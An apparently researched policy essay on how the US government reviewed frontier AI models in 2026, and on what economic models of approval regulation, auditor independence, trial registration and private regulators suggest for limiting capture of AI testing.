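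On 30 October the Trump administration refused to release any of the 30 records it had found about the framework, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index of those records. The framework is seven pages long. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners are and what legal authority the government relies on.

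The government has been much more open about its agreement with developers. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

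The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. Each agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

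### Is this licensing?

In July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post that rejects oversight of models because of its "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its limited launch as voluntary.

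Critics with very different politics disagree. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He had already argued this at length for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and follow an established process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely mainly on the same two episodes.

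Both sides can be right about the facts. Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, but a request has much the same effect as an order if refusing it is risky enough. For example, if a limited launch would cost a developer $50 million and a shutdown $200 million, the developer should accept the request if it thinks refusing carries more than a 25% chance of a shutdown. Before 12 June developers had little reason to expect export controls, but two weeks later OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best models.

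Approval regulation requires both a test and a veto, and the Fable 5 case had only the veto. Export controls let the government take a product off the market quickly, which Carpenter treats as an approximation to a veto, but the evidence came from Amazon rather than from a test the government required. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to approval regulation because officials held the model back while they worked out how to test such models. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. The public does not know what happens to a developer that stays out of the framework, so it cannot tell whether the term describes a lasting system.

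The informal process's one advantage over the FDA's was speed. Anthropic's models were unavailable to most users for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch broadly, whereas the FDA's median review time is eight months even for priority drugs. But officials were deciding on one safeguard and one launch, under great pressure, and they have not publicly committed to acting as quickly next time.

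### An unknown standard

Carpenter and Ting designed their models for an agency with a settled procedure and many applicants. Two episodes cannot test those models, so what follows is inference.

In the models of product approval, a firm knows the approval standard, k. The June order provides for a threshold to determine which AI models the government examines, but not one to determine which are safe enough to release. Developers may learn more in private, since officials can share their assessments with them. But on the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when they should act on a way around a model's safeguards.

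Suppose a developer knows that its model has a quality of 0.35 and thinks k is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.40. It faces a 50% chance of refusal, and testing the model further cannot reduce that chance, because the developer is uncertain about the regulator. It can only wait or improve whatever seems to worry officials. Anthropic's new filter looks like an example of such an improvement. The company says that the filter stopped behaviour that posed little danger, and that it interrupted ordinary programmers more often. But Anthropic might have made the same choice under a strict published standard.

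Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. That is a good reason to classify the test questions, but not to hide which companies take part or what law the government relies on.

### Confidence, familiarity and what developers submit

The government has not published its test results or its reasons, so users know only that it let certain models go ahead. If AI users are like the doctors in Grennan and Town's stent study, who responded to the actual trial results, the review has probably added little to their confidence.

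A verdict alone can still help people who trust the reviewer. Suppose users think a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and a review based on safety would approve 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Approval then raises their estimate to 93%. If they suspect that half of all decisions have nothing to do with safety, and that these approve safe and unsafe models at the same overall rate, approval raises it only to 86%. Suspicion of political motives would therefore remove about half of the review's value to users, even if the suspicion were false.

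The accord could do more for public confidence, which was one of its stated purposes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about the need to convince the public that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But none of the dates the companies accepted in December is for publishing an auditor's findings.

The familiarity advantage is harder to see. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but it lost both models three days after launch. This is weak evidence against Carpenter's theory, because officials' experience with a firm helps only if it reaches the people who decide. Anthropic had worked with the Commerce Department's testing centre, among others, but the public does not know whether the centre had any say in the decision to impose controls. Lawfare notes that the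 June order gave the main role in future reviews to the security agencies instead.

Officials' familiarity with a developer could matter more in future. They will learn a great deal about Anthropic's models from the staff and computing power it has promised, and a small developer could not offer the same. The order also told agencies to design the framework with developers. Conner lists who has access to the framework as an open question, so a newcomer may have to guess at rules that its competitors helped to write.

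A burdensome review might also lead developers not to release some models, which would be an example of an endogenous agenda. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. But many of those employees doubted that their companies could release the strongest models safely, and they would have that worry with or without a government review, so the Axios report is poor evidence that the review is keeping models off the market.

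Developers still have an incentive to avoid review. The government's 30 days come before a model's release to partners, so reviewers might never see a model that the developer uses only for its own work. A developer could also weaken a model's hacking skills to just below the review threshold, which might make the public safer. Researchers could look for either response by comparing models just above and just below the threshold, but they can't do so while the threshold is classified.

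### Whom the reviewers answer to

Lawfare reports that technology leaders pressed Trump not to sign the May draft, which had a 90-day window, and the version he signed in June had a much shorter one. If that account is right, developers deliberately influenced the order in their favour. Capture also requires a loss to the public, and nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better. It would have been a long wait for a product that may be in use for about a year.

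The government's next actions do not fit capture by the leading developers. Within four weeks of the signing, it had shut down one company's best models and restricted another's. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, describes an industry "reeling" from the change, with some people longing for Biden-style regulation. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Amazon asked for the controls, and Amazon's cloud customers also lost Fable 5, though a rival might have gained from Anthropic's trouble.

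Users seem to have had little say. Fable 5 had far more potential users than any patient group has members, but people who want a better chatbot have much less reason to organise than people with a fatal disease.

The president has the clearest influence. White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and his task force set the accord's dates. This is partly ordinary accountability, since voters can hold a president responsible for such decisions. It becomes a more troubling kind of political control if a company's treatment depends on its relationship with the president.

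That suspicion has some basis. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration has gone to court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June controls continued that feud, which began when Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models. The Center for American Progress shares the concern but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The feud cannot explain why officials restricted OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Defense Department.

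The table lists evidence that could separate capture from political control. The government has not released any of these records.

| Record | Would suggest capture | Would suggest political control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the order and the framework | Officials weakened safeguards at developers' request, against technical advice | The White House made changes that had nothing to do with risk |
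| Test results and decisions | Equally risky models got different treatment, to the benefit of a firm that had lobbied for it | Equally risky models got different treatment, to the benefit of a firm that had pleased the president |
| The 12 June letter and the evidence behind it | A competitor sought the controls and misled officials about the danger | Officials chose the controls first and looked for technical reasons afterwards |
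| The list of trusted partners | Developers' preferred customers got early access that others needed as much | Political allies got early access |

The second row matters most because it would let researchers check for unequal treatment without first agreeing on the right standard. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a start, but it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, not what else someone might have obtained from Fable 5.

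The official index lists at least one record relevant to the first row, a draft of the order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony. Comparing it with the version that Trump had been about to sign would show what officials changed immediately after the phone calls.

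## Rules for testing, funding and decision that limit capture

Researchers usually look for capture after a regulator has made its decisions, when much of the evidence is secret or ambiguous. Governments can design testing and approval so that firms gain less by influencing the regulator. Economists and statisticians have modelled such designs since 2019. Their models mostly assume an honest regulator, so they show what such a regulator would choose but do not measure how well a rule resists capture. Some of the honest regulator's choices look like favours to industry.

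### Who controls the research and the standard

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares three ways of dividing power between a firm and a regulator. A product is either good or bad, and both sides start with the same estimate, q, of the probability that it is good. The firm pays for research, and everyone sees the results. The firm gives up when q falls to a lower threshold, and the product goes on sale when q reaches an upper one. The firm gains the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, while users gain g from a good product and lose h from a bad one. Users break even on average when q is h/(g + h).

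- **The firm has authority.** It can ask for approval only once, and the regulator must answer yes or no. The firm stops its research as soon as q reaches the users' break-even point, because further results could only hurt its chances.
- **The regulator can keep asking for more.** It does not pay for the research, so it demands a lot. The firm expects this and gives up sooner after bad results.
- **The regulator commits to a standard in advance.** It chooses a lower standard than it would otherwise demand, because an easier target keeps the firm testing for longer.

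Henry and Ottaviani match these regimes to periods of American drug regulation. Before 1938, firms largely decided when to sell, and doctors decided whether to use the product. The 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence, and the 1962 law let it set standards before trials began.

The table shows the model's solution for one set of illustrative values. The initial belief is 0.40, users gain $1 billion from a good product and lose $1 billion from a bad one, and approval is worth $200 million to the firm. Research that never stopped would cost $200 million in today's money.

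| Regime | Firm gives up at | Approval at | Users' expected gain | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has authority | 0.12 | 0.50 | $0 | $120 million |
| Regulator can keep asking | 0.28 | 0.82 | $111 million | $10 million |
| Regulator commits | 0.21 | 0.72 | $135 million | $30 million |

Throughout the model, both sides do better when the regulator commits to a standard than when it can keep demanding more evidence. But the regulator has to keep its promise to approve the product once q reaches 0.72, even though it would then prefer to wait for more evidence. An observer who saw the approval might suspect capture. Publishing the standard before the research starts would address that suspicion.

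Henry and Ottaviani find that giving the firm authority produces the highest total welfare when research is expensive enough, because the regulator ignores the firm's costs and profits. This conclusion depends on valuing a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of benefit to users. When the starting belief is below the break-even point, users gain nothing on average if the firm has authority, so anyone who cares only about users should reject that regime.

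The US government's review of frontier models in 2026 most resembles the second regime, because officials can ask for more without having published a standard for release. A regulator could commit to the tests it will run, the results that would justify a refusal and the time it will take, though it could hardly promise to ignore newly discovered dangers.

### Standards that change as results arrive

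*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that a regulator can do better than a fixed standard when the firm is free to quit. Suppose the standard is 0.72 and, after poor results, the firm is about to quit. If the regulator lowers the standard to 0.65, the firm may continue, and users would still gain from an approval at that level. Under the best rule, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the firm testing. It never raises the standard again when results improve, and it eventually lets the firm quit.

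Products approved after long testing should therefore include more bad ones, even if the regulator is honest. McClellan's example is the FDA's 2018 proposal to relax the criteria for success in Alzheimer's trials, after many failures had discouraged companies from running them. Aduhelm fits this explanation less well, because Biogen had already finished the trials the FDA relied on. Leniency could not have encouraged Biogen to run those trials, although it might have encouraged other companies to run their own.

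A firm may also know more about its product than the regulator does at the start. McClellan finds that the regulator can then offer a fast track, with a standard that starts lower but rises if early results are poor. Suppose a good product has a 10% chance of poor early results and a bad one has a 60% chance. A firm that is 70% sure its product is good expects a 25% chance of facing the higher standard, while a firm that is only 30% sure expects a 45% chance. This difference discourages less confident firms from pretending to be confident. The FDA's accelerated programmes work somewhat like this, since a drug can lose its place if later trial results are poor.

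An AI developer confident in its safeguards could get a quick review on condition that any serious failure triggered a longer one. This would work only if the developer could not hide the failure.

### Adding withdrawal and liability

A regulator can approve sooner if it can correct its mistakes. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) extends the earlier model to a product that people keep learning about after it goes on sale. The government can require approval, order a withdrawal if the evidence becomes bad enough, or make the firm pay for harm.

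The best combination of liability, approval and withdrawal rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If the firm collects most of the benefit as profit but escapes the cost of harm, it will spend too much effort on weak products. Liability corrects this, and the government can set the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm gives up too easily. The government should then remove liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Henry and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, for which several governments protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

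Many uses of AI also benefit people other than the developer, but that alone does not justify the same lenient approval. The model assumes that courts can make companies pay for harm and that regulators can remove the product. A company worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and nobody can withdraw an AI system whose weights are public. Lenient approval makes more sense when the risks are ordinary, such as faulty code or bad legal advice, because courts can make the developer pay for those harms.

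Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar two-stage design. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. If it chooses a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

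Reopening decisions also has drawbacks. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies when a regulator should promise not to re-evaluate an activity that is expensive to undo. An AI regulator would have less reason to make that promise, because developers keep changing their models after release.

### Tests that firms choose to enter

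A test that rarely passes worthless products may still attract many of them. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the firm's decision whether to run a trial. Suppose a trial costs the firm $50 million and passes 5% of worthless products. If approval is worth $1 billion, a firm that tests a worthless product collects $50 million on average, just enough to cover the trial. If approval is worth $2 billion, it collects $100 million on average, for an average profit of $50 million.

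A firm therefore has no reason to test a worthless product if

chance of wrongly passing ≤ cost of the trial / value of approval

So the standard of proof should rise with the amount a firm stands to earn from approval. If that amount is $10 billion, a $50 million trial should pass no more than 0.5% of worthless products. The rule matters because the mix of products submitted to a regulator is never fixed. In another of Bates and colleagues' examples, a test passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If firms submit 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

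Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, again assuming that trials cost $50 million. The last column shows the profit above which it would pay to test a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Testing a placebo pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive trials | 0.06% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
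| One positive trial out of two | 4.9% | $1 billion |

The usual standard of two trials deters bluffing for nearly all drugs, but the loosest standard does not. Bates and colleagues cite Aduhelm as a case where the FDA accepted evidence that weak. Their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the firm's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay, all of which add to deterrence. It also assumes that the firm knows its drug is worthless. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the share of false approvals depends on what firms privately know and how much risk they will accept, so a regulator cannot calculate it from the test alone.

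A regulator often does not know how much approval is worth to the firm, so Bates and colleagues propose replacing the verdict with a score, called an e-value, that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless. The firm could earn at most the cost of the trial multiplied by the score. A score of 20 on a $50 million trial would allow $1 billion of profit. On average, a worthless product would earn back no more than the cost of its trial, however large its market.

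*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to evidence that builds up over time. The regulator could allow $250 million of profit when the score first reaches 10 and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first level and a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second, however long the firm tests and whenever it stops. Each level is therefore worth at most $25 million on average to a firm with a worthless product, and the two together are worth no more than the cost of a $50 million trial.

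The same method could let an AI developer serve more customers as evidence accumulated. It would suit harms that grow with the number of users, but not a model that could help a single user cause a catastrophe, since limiting profit does not limit that harm.

Testing an AI model also costs little compared with the value of releasing it. If formal tests cost $20 million and release is worth $5 billion, a developer can expect to profit from submitting an unsafe model if the tests wrongly pass more than 0.4% of such models. A regulator also has to count failed attempts, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models gives a developer a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten independent tries. The regulator could also require a deposit that the developer loses if the model fails. With a $500 million deposit, the tests in this example could wrongly pass about 9% of unsafe models and still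 deter developers from submitting them, but few small developers could afford to apply.

### Who pays the tester and who chooses it

None of these calculations holds if the tester reports what the firm wants. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks put the figure at 59%. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, it also paid them more for accuracy. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

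The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random. But it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of independent and dependent auditors, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. It also shows that better reports can change what firms do.

The history of bond ratings suggests that it also matters who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang and colleagues found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers and the difference disappeared.

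Firms may still pay for testing, however. McClellan finds that a regulator can benefit when testing costs the firm more, since a firm that doubts its product is less willing to pay. The Gujarat design keeps this advantage if each firm pays the central fund a fixed charge for its audit. But the firm must not be able to choose the auditor or reward a favourable report.

The White House accord is weak on this point because it leaves developers to hire their own outside auditors. Developers could instead pay into a fund, which an independent body would use to assign auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. The main difficulties are security and expertise. Each new auditor would need access to valuable model weights and time to learn how the model works, and few organisations can do this work. Multi-year assignments would help by making changes of auditor less frequent, as long as the developer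 had no say in whether the auditor continued.

If developers keep choosing their auditors, the government can at least inspect the auditors' work. The United States created a board to inspect financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. For AI, inspectors would need the original test records and enough access to the model to repeat the tests.

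The regulator's budget raises a similar problem. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela (2014) found that American bank regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid them higher fees. The FDA's application fees are safer because a company owes the fee whatever the decision, although the industry still negotiates the programme. For AI, a law could charge large developers a levy set by a fixed formula and pass the money to the testing agency without negotiation. Funding the agency entirely from taxes would remove the industry's influence over its budget but give politicians more influence, and they could cut the agency's funding if it displeased them.

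### Registering tests in advance

A public register makes it harder for a firm to hide failed trials if the firm must list each trial and its main measure of success before the trial starts. McClellan's model assumes that everyone sees the results. He thinks this is reasonable for drugs, partly because regulators can require registration.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when trial registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may have left researchers less freedom to choose a favourable outcome measure after seeing the results. But treatment had also improved over those decades, making it harder for a new drug to show a further benefit, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

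A trial register also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that only 41% of trials covered by an American reporting law had posted their results on time.

An AI company runs so many informal tests that registering all of them would be pointless. The duty to register could cover any test the company intends to cite to a regulator, customer or auditor, along with every repeat of it. The company could keep dangerous details in a confidential version and publish the date, the model, the threshold and whether the model passed. The worst remaining gap would be that a company could run the test privately, adjust the model until it passed, and only then register the official attempt. To guard against this, evaluators would need some questions the company has never seen.

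### Advocates for the public and reviewers' later jobs

Firms take part in every decision that affects them, but most consumers never hear about those decisions. Some American states therefore fund an office to represent consumers before electricity regulators. Stephen Littlechild (2009) found that about three-quarters of the value of Florida's electricity price cuts from the mid-1970s came through settlements negotiated with such an office. The office clearly did more than submit comments, although some of those cuts would presumably have happened without it.

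An office that represents AI users would need the right to see confidential test results, question the developer's experts and appeal against decisions. The office would cost money and slow some reviews. It could also press for quick approval of a powerful model because users want it, even though the people most at risk from a cyberattack may never use the model. The office should therefore have a legal duty to people who do not use the product.

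Rules on later employment are meant to keep reviewers from favoring applicants who might hire them. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit-rating analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But Elisabeth Kempf found that more accurate analysts at Moody's were more likely to get jobs at investment banks. The prospect of a better job can therefore also reward careful work, and a complete ban could backfire by removing that incentive.

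The most sensible rule restricts only the jobs that create a conflict of interest. An AI reviewer could agree not to work for any company whose model they had recently assessed, but still be free to join others. The agency could also re-examine a departing reviewer's recent decisions about the new employer. Even this limited restriction on jobs would make recruitment harder, because only a few companies build frontier models and a reviewer might soon have assessed most of them. The agency might have to pay former reviewers until the restriction ends.

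### Rival reviewers and private regulators

A second reviewer can reveal that the first is too lenient. Federal and state officials take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule that the banks do not control. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal officials lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state officials, although both applied the same rules. The states' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The researchers attributed the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to fewer resources, and found no sign that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Without the rotation, it would have been very hard to tell whether a state's higher ratings reflected lenient officials or healthier banks.

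Competition has the opposite effect when the firm or customer picks the reviewer. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) found that vehicle-emissions testing stations in New York passed more cars when they had more local competitors. A station that failed too many cars could lose business to another nearby. Two AI evaluators could check each other if a government assigned both, but a developer that could choose between them would have reason to pick the easier one. Double review also takes up more of the limited supply of experts and leaves another copy of sensitive information to protect.

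*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market of private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed. The attraction is that private regulators could pay for technical staff and adapt faster than an agency.

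The proposal would cover Clark's own company, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to reject it. Its weak point is that developers choose their regulators, which puts pressure on regulators to be lenient. The government can counter that pressure only if it can measure outcomes, as it can for frequent harms such as leaks of personal data. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, every private regulator has a perfect record of preventing it, so the government couldn't use outcomes to identify a lax regulator until one failed.

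The closest warning comes from Europe, where manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay a private body to certify their products. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The case shows that licensing certifiers and letting manufacturers choose among them is not enough. It does not prove that private certification is worse than public certification, because PIP's fraud might have fooled a public agency too.

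Private review has also served the public. In 1905, a year before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, the American Medical Association set up a council to check the contents of medicines. The council published a list of approved products, and the association's journal refused advertisements for misbranded ones. Henry and Ottaviani argue that doctors were suitable evaluators because they represented patients. An AI equivalent might be a body funded by hospitals, banks and other large customers, which bear some of the losses when a model fails. These customers would still have little reason to pay for protecting everyone else.

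*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting certified developers from some lawsuits as a further incentive. Henry and colleagues' results support this protection only where a product's benefits to others are large. If the private regulator is weak, the protection also blocks lawsuits that might have exposed the problem.

### Where the safeguards conflict

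Independent funding and employment limits do not remove the advantage of familiar firms, because the regulator still knows those firms. Changing which companies each reviewer handles might weaken friendships, but Carpenter's conjecture about staff turnover suggests that small firms would suffer most. Newcomers would benefit more from published test methods, early technical advice for every applicant and good records of small firms' past submissions. Familiar firms would still have some advantage, because a long safety record is real evidence.

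Stricter proof can also keep good products away. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models firms that choose whether to enter and how large a trial to run. At a critical standard of proof, a product no better than existing ones just breaks even. A stricter test deters no more of these products, because their makers are already staying out, but it drives away effective products with modest revenues. Using rough public data, the paper suggests that a regulator could accept a 10–20% chance of a false positive for a cancer drug with lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, compared with the FDA's usual limit of 5%.

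Bates and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, mostly because they count different costs. Hossain and colleagues include about $650 million of research and development, or 13% of $5 billion. Bates and colleagues count only a $50 million final trial, or 1%. The larger figure is right for a company deciding whether to begin a project, and the smaller one is right for a company that has already paid for everything except the final trial and is deciding whether to bluff. AI developers are usually in the second position because they have already paid to train the model by the time formal tests begin.

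Suppose a $50 million trial passes 80% of effective products and 5% of worthless ones. If the regulator lowers the pass rate for worthless products to 0.5% without requiring a larger trial, an effective product's chance of passing falls to about 46%. An effective product worth $100 million if approved then goes from an expected profit of $30 million to an expected loss of $4 million, so its maker doesn't run the trial. A $100 million payoff is too small to make testing a worthless product profitable under either rule.

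A public subsidy for half the trial's cost would restore the effective product's expected profit to $21 million. But if the regulator gave the same subsidy for a product worth $10 billion if approved, a company testing an ineffective one would go from breaking even to earning $25 million on average. Subsidies for safety tests should therefore go to products with small markets, such as specialised medical models, and not to the most valuable general models.
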